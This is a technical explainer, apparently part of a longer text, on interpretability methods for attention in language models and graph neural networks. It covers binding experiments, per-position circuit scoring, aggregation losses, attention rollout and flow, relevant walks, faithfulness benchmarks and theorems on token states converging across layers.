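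$$1 - \frac{d}{w} \;\text{ for a window of } w > d \text{ tokens}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{i-d+1}{i+1}} \;\text{ for global attention at position } i.$$

For two tokens 64 apart, a window of 128 gives a similarity of 0.5 anywhere in the text. Global attention gives 0.97 at position 1,000 and 0.996 at position 8,000, where nearby and distant tokens are hard to tell apart. Dawes and colleagues trained mixed models of up to 350 million parameters and found that the preference for nearby tokens grew stronger during training. They also cite earlier probes that found absolute position in models using only global attention without positional encodings, but not in mixed models. Failing to find absolute position in a mixed model therefore doesn't show that the model lacks information about token order.

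The two kinds of attention also seem to have different roles. In the mixed models of *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026), attention without position encodings spread more widely than rotary attention and did more to roughly locate the relevant part of a long text. Adding noise to the rotary attention harmed long-context performance more than adding it to the attention without encodings.

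### One head, many activations

A layer uses the same weights at every token, so one head produces 1,000 outputs for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, and its role may differ from one token to the next. An analyst measuring the head's importance therefore has a score for each token, and must either combine the scores or report them separately.

Combining them is risky. Suppose that patching gives these scores for three heads at four positions, where a positive score means that the head helps the correct answer:

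| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Sum | Sum of absolute values | Largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 10 | −9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 19 | 10 |
| Head B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Head C | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The plain sum ranks head A last because its effects, though the largest, cancel out. Summing absolute values fixes this but still ranks B above C, whose whole effect is at one position. Averages rank the heads the same way as sums. He and colleagues average over nodes and take the absolute value only at the end, so effects can cancel there too.

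Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured how much this matters in GPT-2 small, using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They ranked the connections between model parts by estimated importance and looked at the top 1%. Letting scores cancel across positions changed 17.1% of that list. Ranking by the largest score at any position, rather than by the sum of absolute scores, changed 17.5%. Using the same ranking method on different subsets of the data changed less than 4%.

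They address this by scoring each connection at each position. An attention head at one token connects to an earlier token through that token's key and value, so these edges belong to both the component graph and the token graph. Scoring the key and value separately also helps show whether the earlier token affects where the head attends or what information it takes from that token.

An analyst can't simply average per-position scores over many prompts, because the fifth token may be a name in one and a verb in another. The analyst first has to align tokens by role rather than index. Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans and sum the scores within each span. In the earlier task of completing a war's end year, the subject span contains "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another.

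The choice of spans affects the result. Human annotators gave the last two digits of the starting year their own span, but a language model that saw only the prompts put all four digits in one span. Small circuits found with the language model's spans matched the full model less well. Telling the language model which tokens most affected the predictions led it to split the year as the humans had. A span that mixes large positive and negative scores probably needs splitting. The method also requires the spans to come in the same order in every prompt, so active and passive sentences would need separate analyses.

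With suitable spans, position-aware circuits in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B matched the full model's predictions with far fewer edges than circuits that ignore position. Part of this reduction comes from how edges are counted, since a circuit that ignores position has to include each edge at every token. But the differences in the rankings show that ignoring position also leads to selecting the wrong edges.

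It's worth computing both averaged and per-position scores. If the two rankings agree, the simpler circuit is enough. When a head scores near zero on average but has large scores at single positions, only the per-position scores show its role.

### Position or content?

An attention head may play a role at a particular token because of the token's position or because of its content. Prompts built from a single template can't separate these explanations, because the same kind of word always appears in the same position. Changing position and content independently separates them.

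Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, did this for binding, which is how a model keeps track of which attribute belongs to which entity. They told the model that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked where one of them lives. They ran most of their tests on LLaMA-30B.

To swap contents, they replaced the state at "France" with the state at a country from another prompt. The model then gave that country's capital for Alice and did not change its answer for Bob. To swap positions, they kept the states but altered their rotary encodings, so that attention scores were computed as if the two names had changed places. The answers hardly changed. Swapping the countries' positions in the same way shifted the answers only slightly towards whichever country came later, regardless of who lived there.

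So the pairing depended on something stored in the states, which Feng and Steinhardt found behaves like a vector added to each state. They estimated the average difference between the states of second and first countries, then added it to the first country's state and subtracted it from the second's. Accuracy on the original pairs fell from 0.99 to 0.00 for one person and from 1.00 to 0.03 for the other, because the model now paired Alice with Thailand. When they also made the matching change to the names, accuracy returned to 0.97 and 0.99. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

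The binding vectors mark which pair came first and which came second, and this label stays with the state when its rotary position changes. The label therefore encodes position as order of appearance rather than as the token's index.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested how well such labels work when there are many pairs. A simple test would be to take the prompt "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam. What does Joe love?" and patch in the last token's state from a version with the two clauses reversed. The model should answer "ale" if it retrieves by position and "jam" if it retrieves by content, but it would also answer "jam" if the patch did nothing.

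Their design avoids this by giving every explanation its own answer. The original prompt pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks about Tim. The other prompt pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks about Ann. After the last token's state moves from the second prompt to the first, there are four possible answers:

- "jam" if the state holds a position, because Ann is second in the other prompt and Joe's jam is second in the original;
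- "ale" if it holds the name Ann, which they call the lexical mechanism;
- "pie" if it holds a pointer to the answer itself, the reflexive mechanism;
- "tea" if the patch has no effect.

The patch has to come just before the layers that retrieve the answer. If it comes one layer too late, the state already contains the answer, so "pie" would no longer be evidence of a pointer.

With 20 pairs or larger groups, position controlled the answer near the start and end of the list. In the middle, it explained only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's behaviour, and the other two mechanisms mostly controlled the answer. The causal mask helps explain why a pointer is necessary. In "Tim loves tea", the state at "Tim" can't contain "tea", which comes later, so the model can't answer a question about who loves tea by matching "tea" at Tim's token.

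Gur-Arieh and colleagues also built a formula that combines the three mechanisms and compared its predictions with the model's answer probabilities after patching. On a scale where 1 means identical, the combined formula scored 0.95. Exact retrieval by position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 scored by a uniform guess. Earlier studies that found mainly positional retrieval had often used only two or three pairs, so every pair was near an end of the list.

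The mixture also depends on the encodings. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) applied this test to 22 models and measured the ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive ones combined. The ratio was at least 0.59 in every model that uses the same rotary encoding in every layer, and at most 0.53 in every model that varies its encoding between layers. The gap is narrow, and the models differ in many other ways.

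A controlled comparison of three small models is more convincing. The ratio was 0.30 with rotary encodings and global attention in every layer. It rose to 0.40 when half the layers used sliding-window attention instead, and fell to 0.14 when the encodings were also removed from the remaining global layers. This last model was better at finding several relevant items in a long text but worse at telling similar ones apart, which is consistent with retrieval by content. An account of binding developed on Llama or Qwen may therefore not hold for models with mixed encodings, so the swap experiments need to be repeated on those models.

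## Tracing messages after they have been averaged

Even if a model can distinguish its tokens, some differences between inputs disappear when an attention head merges the tokens' messages into one vector. The aggregation method determines which ones.

### What each aggregation discards

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, worked this out for sums, means and maxima. They treat a node's neighbours as a multiset, which is a collection without order in which items can repeat. Let a be the vector (1, 0) and b the vector (0, 1):

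| Neighbours | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1) |
| {a, b, b} | (1, 2) | (1/3, 2/3) | (1, 1) |
| {a, a, b, b} | (2, 2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1) |

The sum is different in all three cases. The mean is the same for the first and last, because a and b occur in the same proportions, and the maximum is the same for all three. Xu and colleagues prove that in general, if a suitable function transforms the states first, the sum gives the exact multiset (up to some maximum size), the mean gives only the proportions, and the maximum gives only which items occur. Without the transformation, different multisets can have the same sum; for example, 1 and 5 have the same sum as 3 and 3. If each distinct item has its own coordinate, the sum is a list of counts.

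The loss can be severe in practice. In two sets of graphs from Reddit, Xu and colleagues gave every node the same starting state, so only the structure of the graph could distinguish the classes. On the set with two classes, a GNN that summed messages reached 92.4% accuracy, while one that averaged them reached 50.0%, which is chance. On several other datasets, the two were within a few points. Xu and colleagues point out that a mean keeps as much information as a sum when node states rarely repeat.

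They didn't analyse attention-weighted means, but the extension is short. To a given receiving token, all tokens with the same state have the same score and the same value. If state $t$ occurs $n_t$ times, with score $s_t$ and value $v_t$, the head's output is

$$\text{head} = \frac{\sum_t n_t\, e^{s_t} v_t}{\sum_t n_t\, e^{s_t}}.$$

Doubling every $n_t$ doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so attention's output stays the same, as a plain mean would. Unlike a plain mean, attention uses scores to shift the proportions towards some tokens. When the scores differ enough, nearly all the weight goes to the highest-scoring token, which is why Lee places attention between the mean and the maximum.

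Because the weights add up to 1, a head also has no simple way to output zero. Liu, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers*, say that the output can't be zero unless the relevant values are zero. That is slightly too strong, since values of 5 and −5 with equal weights also give zero, but such cancellation isn't reliable. They add a gate that multiplies each entry of the head's output by a number between 0 and 1, computed from the receiving token's state. The gate can shrink the output without changing how the head divides its attention. It can't recover a count lost in the averaging, because it acts afterward.

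### Recovering a count with one marked token

A transformer with no positional encodings and no causal mask computes the same state for a in "a b" as in "a a b b", and likewise for b. If a head's exponentiated scores for a and b are 3 and 1, and their values are 4 and 0, the head outputs (3 × 4 + 0)/4 = 3 for the short input and (6 × 4 + 0)/8 = 3 for the long one. The residual connection and the MLP work on each token separately, so each token's state still matches across the two inputs at the end of the layer. The next layer starts from the same two states in the same proportions, so the same argument applies to it. Adding heads, layers or dimensions therefore doesn't make the states differ.

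Adding one marked token to each input changes this. If all scores are equal, the mark's attention weight is 1/3 among three tokens and 1/5 among five. A head that gives the mark a value of 1 and every other token a value of 0 outputs these weights, and an MLP can convert them into a count. The averaging is as lossy as before, but the two inputs now have different proportions because the mark occurs once in each.

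The causal construction in the previous section obtained $1/t$ in the same way, and it has the same weakness in long inputs. If a model seems to count by averaging, the analyst should look for the token that serves as the mark, often the start-of-text token, and check whether the count fails without it.

### What later layers lose and what an analyst can recover

Merging the messages limits what the model can use afterwards, but an analyst who records the run still has every term of the sum. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write each term as $w_{ij} f(h_j)$, where $f(h_j)$ is the value vector after the output matrix. Within a layer, these terms add up exactly to the head's output. In the earlier worked example, the messages from A, B and C were 1, 0 and 2. Another input might produce 3, 0 and 0. Later layers at the receiving token get a 3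 in both cases and can't recover which tokens it came from, but the analyst can see this in the recorded terms.

If two inputs give the same merged state, no probe on that state can separate them. A probe trained on the individual messages can separate 1, 0, 2 from 3, 0, 0, even though both average to 1, so its success would be misleading evidence about what information the model has at that token. Probing the merged state shows what information is available to later layers, and analysts can then use the separate messages to find out where that information came from.

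A failed probe at one token also doesn't mean that the whole model has lost the information. The source tokens have their own states, and a later head may be able to read from them directly.

Patching a single edge is straightforward for the same reason. The analyst subtracts the old message and adds one from another run:

$$\text{new output} = \text{old output} - w_{ij} f(h_j) + w'_{ij} f(h'_j).$$

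Replacing C's message of 2 with a 5 raises the output from 3 to 6. The harder question is whether the other attention weights should change too. Suppose A and B each have an exponentiated score of 10 and a value of 4, while C has a score of 1 and a value of 0:

| Intervention | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 80/21 ≈ 3.81 |
| Set A's message to zero, keep the other weights | 40/21 ≈ 1.90 |
| Remove A before the softmax | 40/11 ≈ 3.64 |
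| Remove A and B before the softmax | 0 |

The edge from A carries half the output, but removing it before the softmax changes almost nothing because most of A's attention weight shifts to B. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) studies such compensation in language models under the name attention self-repair. An analyst who removes edges one at a time before the softmax could conclude that neither A nor B matters, although together they supply the whole output. A simple check is to remove suspected duplicates together.

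Running a separate patch for every edge is slow in a large model. Edge attribution patching estimates the effects by multiplying the change in each message by the slope of the model's answer score with respect to that message. This estimate can be inaccurate when the score doesn't change linearly with the message, so some versions average the slope over points between the two runs. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) contrasts edge attribution patching, which scores each directed connection between components, with node attribution patching, which gives one score to a whole component, such as a head.

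### Why a weight is not a message

In the earlier worked example, B had the largest attention weight but contributed nothing because its value was 0. To see how often large weights fall on small vectors in a trained model, Kobayashi and colleagues measured the weights and the lengths of $f(h_j)$ on 992 Wikipedia passages in BERT, a language model without a causal mask that learns to fill in hidden words. Earlier researchers had found that many BERT heads give large weights to the separator, a special token that marks the end of a passage, but that changing these weights hardly affected the model's predictions. The changes had little effect because the largest weights on separators tended to fall on the shortest vectors. The rank correlation between the attention weight and the length of $f(h_j)$ was −0.69 for separators, compared with only −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

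Common words also had shorter vectors. A word's frequency rank, where 1 is the most common word, had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector but only 0.06 with its attention weight. A map of the attention weights would therefore show little of how BERT reduces the influence of common words.

A translation test gives some outside evidence. Kobayashi and colleagues trained German-to-English transformers, used attention to guess which German word matched each English one, and compared the guesses with a reference alignment. When they paired the German word with the English word the model had just read, the error rate in the best layer was 29.8% with attention weights and 25.0% with message lengths. Two standard alignment programs had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. Errors were higher when they paired the German word with the English word the model was about to produce, but message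 lengths still did better than weights (41.4% against 47.7%).

This shows that message lengths follow word correspondences better than weights do, but it doesn't show that the model needs the longest messages to translate. Length also ignores direction. Messages of 4, −4 and 1 have lengths 4, 4 and 1, but the first two cancel, so the output is 1. Cunningham and Cirone's contribution measure, discussed earlier in connection with pruning, accounts for direction.

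### Following messages through several layers

The exact decomposition covers one layer. In the next layer, each value vector comes from a state that already mixes several sources, so the analyst has to trace the messages back through earlier layers.

On a complete graph of $n$ tokens, a route from one given token to another over $L$ layers passes through $L-1$ intermediate token states, with $n$ choices for each, so there are $n^{L-1}$ routes. Ten tokens and four layers give 1,000 routes, while 1,000 tokens and 32 layers give $10^{93}$. A causal mask removes many of these but leaves far too many to list. Choosing a head at each step multiplies the number further.

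The MLPs cause a different problem, because their output can't always be divided uniquely among the messages that contributed to it. Suppose a neuron outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 3, and 0 otherwise. Two messages of 2 together produce an output of 1, but either alone produces 0. The network doesn't compute how to split the credit, so giving each message half is a convention. Every method below either needs such a convention or leaves the MLPs out.

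Attention rollout leaves them out. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the heads in each layer to get a matrix of attention weights $W^\ell$, then mix it equally with the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection. Multiplying the results gives the rollout:

$$A^\ell = \tfrac12 W^\ell + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = A^L A^{L-1} \cdots A^1.$$

Each entry of $R$ is the sum, over all routes, of the product of the weights along each route, as *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) writes out for two layers. Matrix multiplication computes this sum without listing the routes.

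Take two tokens, X and Y, and two layers. In layer 1, X gives weights of 0.6 to X and 0.4 to Y, and Y gives 0.2 to X and 0.8 to Y. In layer 2, X gives 0.4 to X and 0.6 to Y. With the residual term, the layer 1 weights become 0.8 and 0.2 for X and 0.1 and 0.9 for Y. X's layer 2 weights become 0.7 and 0.3. For the final state of X, rollout gives

$$X: 0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.59, \qquad Y: 0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.41.$$

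Attention flow, also from Abnar and Zuidema, treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes and finds the most that could flow between two ends. A route can carry no more than its narrowest pipe, and routes that share a pipe share its capacity. In the example, the flow between X's final state and input Y is 0.2 through X and 0.3 through Y, or 0.5 in all. The flow to input X is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. The analyst computes these flows separately, so they don't have to add up to 1. They also take much longer to compute, since the time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens.

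Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer transformer without a causal mask that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and measured the change in the predicted probability of the right answer. They also used the gradient of the output with respect to each input as a second measure of importance. The table gives the average rank correlations for the last layer. It also includes correlations with gradients for DistilBERT, a second model, trained to classify the sentiment of text.

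| | Verb task, word replacement | Verb task, gradients | Sentiment, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

The gain on the verb task is large, but the raw weights of the first layer already had a correlation of 0.69 with word replacement, so simply using that layer would have done about as well as rollout. None of the methods was much use on the sentiment model.

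*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that Abnar and Zuidema didn't test the methods against relevance labels from outside the model. Such labels would show whether the highlighted words make sense to people, but a model may rely on words that people wouldn't consider relevant. The more serious problem for tracing what a model does is that rollout assumes value vectors are equal in size and gives the residual connection half the weight in every layer, whatever the actual sizes are. The ranking of sources is unreliable if it changes when the analyst sets the residual share to 0.3 or 0.7.

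### Walks through a graph network

Rollout adds up the routes, so it doesn't show which ones mattered. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) scores each route separately. It calls these routes walks, and each walk names one node per layer, from the input to the output. The paper's method, GNN-LRP, starts with the network's output and works backwards, dividing the score at each layer among the incoming messages roughly in proportion to their contributions.

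Suppose the output is 12 at node C, with 8 arriving from A and 4 from B in the last layer. In the layer before, A's state came three quarters from A itself and one quarter from B, and B's state came entirely from B. The walks then score:

- A → A → C: 6
- B → A → C: 2
- B → B → C: 4

A method that rates only input nodes would assign a score of 6 to both A and B, without showing that a third of B's influence went through A.

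The method builds on the fact that each layer of a GNN uses the input graph once. The layers multiply, so in a network of $T$ layers the edges affect the output in groups of $T$. For networks built from piecewise linear functions without bias terms, Schnake and colleagues prove that the output splits exactly into contributions from these groups. GNN-LRP replaces the derivatives in this result with rules less sensitive to noise. In a transformer, the edges depend on the token states, so the analyst would have to hold the attention weights fixed to get a similar split.

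To test faithfulness, Schnake and colleagues added nodes to an empty graph in the order that should raise the output fastest, and removed nodes from a full graph in the order that should change it least. They used these tests to compare GNN-LRP with several other methods on networks trained on synthetic graphs, sentence trees, molecules and images. GNN-LRP scored best in every removal test, and in every addition test except the one on sentiment, where a method that selects important edges scored 20.23 against GNN-LRP's 20.05. Scoring interactions between words also helped on sentiment, which makes sense because "not" changes the meaning of other words.

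The basic algorithm needs a forward and backward pass for every walk. Under the definition in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026), a complete graph of 20 tokens has $20^4$ = 160,000 walks over three layers if walks can start and end at any token. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) avoids listing them all by passing the best partial scores from layer to layer. This finds the highest-scoring walks in polynomial time, exactly for walks between neurons and approximately for walks between nodes. The method works for any feed-forward network, but a short list of top walks may omit most of the total influence if it is spread over millions of weak walks.

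### Information-flow routes in language models

The backward search by Ferrando and Voita is more local. It keeps an edge if the edge's share of the state it feeds into is above a threshold. Residual connections count as edges, so information can stay at a token as well as move between tokens. Treating each MLP as a single edge avoids dividing its output among sources.

The search needs only one ordinary run of the model. Ferrando and Voita processed a batch of 50 examples in 5 seconds, while an automated patching method reportedly took 8 minutes on the same task.

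The algorithm tests each edge separately, so a route can pass at every step and still contribute very little. With a threshold of 4%, the algorithm keeps a chain of five edges that each supply 10% of the next state, although the product of the five shares is only 0.001%. It would also drop fifty edges that each supply 2% of a state, even though together they make up the whole state. If the graph omits most of the contributions to a state, the threshold is too high for a complete account.

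To check their method, Ferrando and Voita compared the routes it found in GPT-2 small with circuits that other researchers had found by patching. In one task, the model had to complete the earlier prompt about Mary and John with "Mary". The routes consisted largely of the known heads, plus some others that were active for nearly every prompt. The extra heads disappeared from the routes when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for prompts with three different names, so these heads probably help with this kind of sentence in general rather than with finding the repeated name.

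In Llama 2-7B, heads that mostly read from the previous token were almost always the most important in their layers. Some of the most important heads for addition were among the least important on ordinary text. A patching study of one narrow task may therefore give a poor idea of which heads matter elsewhere.

Agreement with known circuits is encouraging, but a stronger test is to keep only the selected edges and see whether the model still behaves the same way. Researchers call a circuit faithful to the extent that it does. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark for this with four tasks and five models. Its two scores, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) sets them out, average over circuits $C_k$ of every size $k$, from none of the model to all of it:

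$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - F(C_k)|\, dk,$$

where $F$ is 1 if the circuit matches the full model on the task. CPR rewards circuits that perform well, and CMD measures how far they are from the model's own performance. If $F$ is 0.5 for the smaller half of the sizes and 1.5 for the larger half, CPR is 1, the same as for a perfect match, but CMD is 0.5. A circuit can do better than the full model by leaving out parts that work against the right answer, so CMD is the better guide to whether an explanation describes the model.

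The benchmark includes information-flow routes, edge attribution patching and mask optimisation methods that learn which edges to keep. Mueller and colleagues found that attribution and mask optimisation located circuits best. Information-flow routes are still useful for suggesting candidates because they are fast, but the analyst should test those candidates by intervention before calling them a circuit.

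### Attention Graphs

El and colleagues apply the message-passing view of transformers back to GNNs by combining all of a model's attention weights into one graph over its input nodes, called an Attention Graph. They average the heads in each layer and multiply the resulting matrices across layers, which gives $W^2 W^1$ for a two-layer model. This product shows how much each node attends to every other, directly or through one intermediate node.

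Unlike rollout, this product has no residual term. In the example with X and Y, it gives X a share of 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36 and Y a share of 0.64, whereas rollout gave 0.59 and 0.41. The two methods therefore disagree about which input matters more, even though they use the same attention weights.

The experiments covered seven datasets in which a model classifies the nodes of a graph. Cora and Citeseer are networks of scientific papers linked by citations, and most links join papers on the same topic. Chameleon and Squirrel are networks of Wikipedia articles, and Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin are networks of university web pages. In these five, most links join nodes of different classes. El and colleagues used models with one or two layers and one or two heads per layer. Some could attend only to neighbours in the input graph. The most informative comparison is between two models that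 could attend to every node. One learned its attention freely, while the other increased the attention score between two nodes by one divided by the distance between them.

The comparison between an Attention Graph and the input graph uses only the attention weights above a threshold, chosen so that the two graphs have about the same number of edges. The F1 score combines precision, the share of the kept edges that are in the input graph, with recall, the share of the input graph's edges that were kept. In the table, the F1 ranges cover all four model sizes, and the accuracies are for two layers and two heads. The chance column is the share of all possible edges that are in the input graph, which is roughly the F1 score of a random graph with the same number of edges.

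| Dataset | F1, distance bonus (%) | F1, free attention (%) | Chance (%) | Accuracy, bonus / free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 37–62 | 0.1–0.4 | 0.1 | 0.86 / 0.69 |
| Citeseer | 28–42 | 0.1–0.7 | 0.1 | 0.74 / 0.69 |
| Chameleon | 28–59 | 0.4–1.2 | 0.7 | 0.63 / 0.50 |
| Squirrel | 49–86 | 0.1–0.5 | 0.8 | 0.44 / 0.36 |
| Cornell | 44–61 | 0.2–1.3 | 0.9 | 0.62 / 0.70 |
| Texas | 45–58 | 0.6–3.7 | 1.0 | 0.75 / 0.77 |
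| Wisconsin | 41–59 | 0.9–1.5 | 0.8 | 0.78 / 0.81 |

With free attention, the overlap never reached 4%, and on most datasets it was close to chance. The bonus raised it to between 28% and 86%. But the bonus gave those models the distances, so the higher overlap doesn't mean that they discovered the input graph. The bonus multiplies a direct neighbour's exponentiated score by about 1.65 relative to that of a node two steps away, which may be enough to put many neighbours above the threshold.

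El and colleagues conclude that on graphs whose links mostly join nodes of different classes, models can reach similar accuracy in different ways. The accuracies support this for the three sets of web pages, although these graphs are small (183 to 251 nodes) and the results varied considerably between runs. Free attention was 13 points worse on Chameleon, 8 points worse on Squirrel, and also clearly worse on Cora, and when accuracy differs this much, different attention patterns are less surprising.

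With the distance bonus, nodes attended strongly to themselves, especially in two-layer models, which suggests these models relied mainly on each node's own features. With free attention, a few "reference nodes" received high attention from all the others. El and colleagues suggest the models classify a node by comparing it with these references.

That is plausible but untested. Attention Graphs contain only attention weights, so a reference node could have a short value vector and contribute little, as BERT's separators do. Multiplying the layers' attention matrices also makes the pattern more likely. Each row of $W^2 W^1$ is an average of the rows of $W^1$, so the rows become more alike, and a node that received high average attention in layer 1 appears to receive high attention from every node. This may partly explain why the reference nodes stood out more in two-layer models, though it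 can't explain the ones in single-layer models. To test the idea, one could measure the reference nodes' messages, or replace their values and check whether the other nodes' classifications change.

El and colleagues acknowledge that matrix multiplication may miss non-linear interactions between layers, and that merging heads and layers into one matrix may oversimplify what the model does. The largest models they tested had two layers with two heads, and the only task was node classification. They justify averaging the heads by showing that different heads' attention weights were positively correlated, but they checked this in one-layer models, and the correlation was weakest with free attention. In a language model with dozens of heads per layer, averaging may also hide a specialised head.

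## Checking whether token states have converged

Tokens that average over the same messages get similar results, so many layers of averaging could leave every token in a prompt with nearly the same state. Probing would then reveal little, and patching would no longer show which token held a piece of information. Several theorems predict this outcome for simplified networks. In trained language models, whether token states seem to have converged depends a good deal on how one measures similarity.

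### Three measures that can disagree

Dirichlet energy adds up the squared distances between the states of connected nodes:

$$E(H) = \sum_{(i,j)} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

Arroyo and colleagues use this form, while Lee averages over the nodes. If every pair of tokens is connected and counted once, the energy of $N$ tokens is $N$ times the sum of their squared distances from the mean state, so it measures how far the states spread around their mean.

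Mean cosine similarity averages the cosine over all pairs of states and ignores their lengths.

Effective rank is roughly the number of directions in which the states vary, and it has several definitions. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (Zhang and Papyan, 2026) subtracts the mean state, then counts the principal components needed to cover a set share of the variance, such as 99%. Principal components are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the states vary along them.

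The table compares these measures on pairs of states. Relative spread is the square root of the states' summed squared distances from their mean, divided by the square root of their summed squared lengths. Rank is the number of linearly independent directions among the states, counted without subtracting the mean.

| States | Energy | Cosine | Relative spread | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0.71 | 2 |
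| (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) | 0.02 | 0 | 0.71 | 2 |
| (10, 1) and (10, −1) | 4 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (3, 0) | 4 | 1 | 0.45 | 1 |

Shrinking both states in the second row cuts the energy a hundredfold but doesn't make their directions any more alike. The states in the third row appear almost merged by cosine, but their energy is higher than in the first row. They share a large first coordinate and differ completely in the second. The states in the last row appear fully converged by both cosine and rank, but their lengths clearly differ.

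Subtracting the mean from (10, 1) and (10, −1) leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. This reveals a difference that the raw cosine obscured, but any two distinct states would end up opposite, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. For $N$ centred states of equal length, the mean cosine between pairs is always $-1/(N-1)$, or about −0.008 for 128 tokens, however close together the original states were. So a low cosine after subtracting the prompt's own mean isn't evidence against convergence. It's safer to subtract a mean taken from many other texts and also report the relative spread.

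### The convergence theorems

Oono and Suzuki (2019), in *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification*, studied graph convolutional networks. A layer of such a network averages neighbouring states with fixed weights that depend on the nodes' degrees, multiplies the result by a learned matrix and sets negative entries to zero. It has no residual connection. They proved that

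$$d(H^{\ell}) \le (s\lambda)^{\ell}\, d(H^0),$$

where $d$ is the distance from a set of states that carry almost no information. The number $s$ is the most that any layer's learned matrix can stretch a vector, and $\lambda$, which is below 1 and depends on the graph, limits how much of the distance survives the averaging. If $s = 1.2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the distance falls by at least 40% per layer and is below 1% of its original value after ten layers. If $s\lambda$ is 1 or more, the theorem guarantees nothing.

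In the limit, the states of nodes in the same connected part of the graph point in the same direction, with lengths proportional to √(degree + 1). Their cosine similarities therefore approach 1, but the states of nodes with different degrees can remain different, as in the last row of the table.

Denser graphs tend to have a smaller $\lambda$. On a complete graph with equal weights, $\lambda$ is zero and every node receives the same average, so the states converge in a single layer. Without residual connections, an attention layer can keep tokens distinct only if they attend differently.

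As tokens become alike, they also attend alike, which speeds up the convergence. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved this for networks made only of attention layers, with no mask, residual connections or MLPs. Let $r_\ell$ be the spread of the states around a common vector after layer $\ell$, in a norm chosen for the proof. Then

$$r_{\ell+1} \le c\, r_\ell^3, \qquad c = \frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

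where $H$ is the number of heads and $\beta$ bounds the size of their weight matrices. The cube comes from three deviations multiplied together. Differences between tokens' attention patterns depend on how far the receiving token and the sending token each deviate from the common vector. These differences then act on the deviations of the values, which contribute the third factor.

With $c = 1$ and a spread of 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125, then 0.002, then 0.000000007. Halving at each layer would leave 0.06 after three layers. Over $L$ layers the exponent grows to $3^L$, which is why Dong and colleagues call the convergence doubly exponential. But the bound shrinks only if $\sqrt{c}\,r$ is initially below 1. With $c = 1$ and a spread of 2, it grows to 8 and then 512. In experiments, Dong and colleagues found convergence in more cases than the bound guarantees. Adding MLPs weakens the guarantee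 because it multiplies $c$ by the most that an MLP can stretch differences.

The proof needs every token to attend to every other, which rules out the causal mask. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, removed this restriction. Their first theorem covers single-head attention without normalisation, residual connections or MLPs. Every token must be able to attend to itself, the query and key matrices must stay bounded, and so must the product of the value matrices. There must also be at least one token whose information can reach all the others, directly or through intermediate tokens. With a causal mask, this is the first token. The spread after $\ell$ layers is then at most

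$$C\,(1-\varepsilon^r)^{\ell/r},$$

where $C$ is a constant, $\varepsilon$ is a lower bound on the permitted attention weights, and $r$ is the number of steps the information needs to reach the furthest token. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, then after 32 layers the factor multiplying $C$ is 0.03 for $r = 1$ and 0.85 for $r = 2$. Sliding-window attention has a large $r$, so it should converge more slowly.

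The theorem gives only a weak guarantee for long prompts. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, $\varepsilon$ can't exceed 0.001, because the last token's weights add up to 1. With a causal mask, the factor after 32 layers is then still about 0.97. States may converge much faster than that, but the theorem doesn't show it. They may also converge within a single attention layer as the prompt grows. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) describes an earlier result on this effect, called "rank collapse in width".

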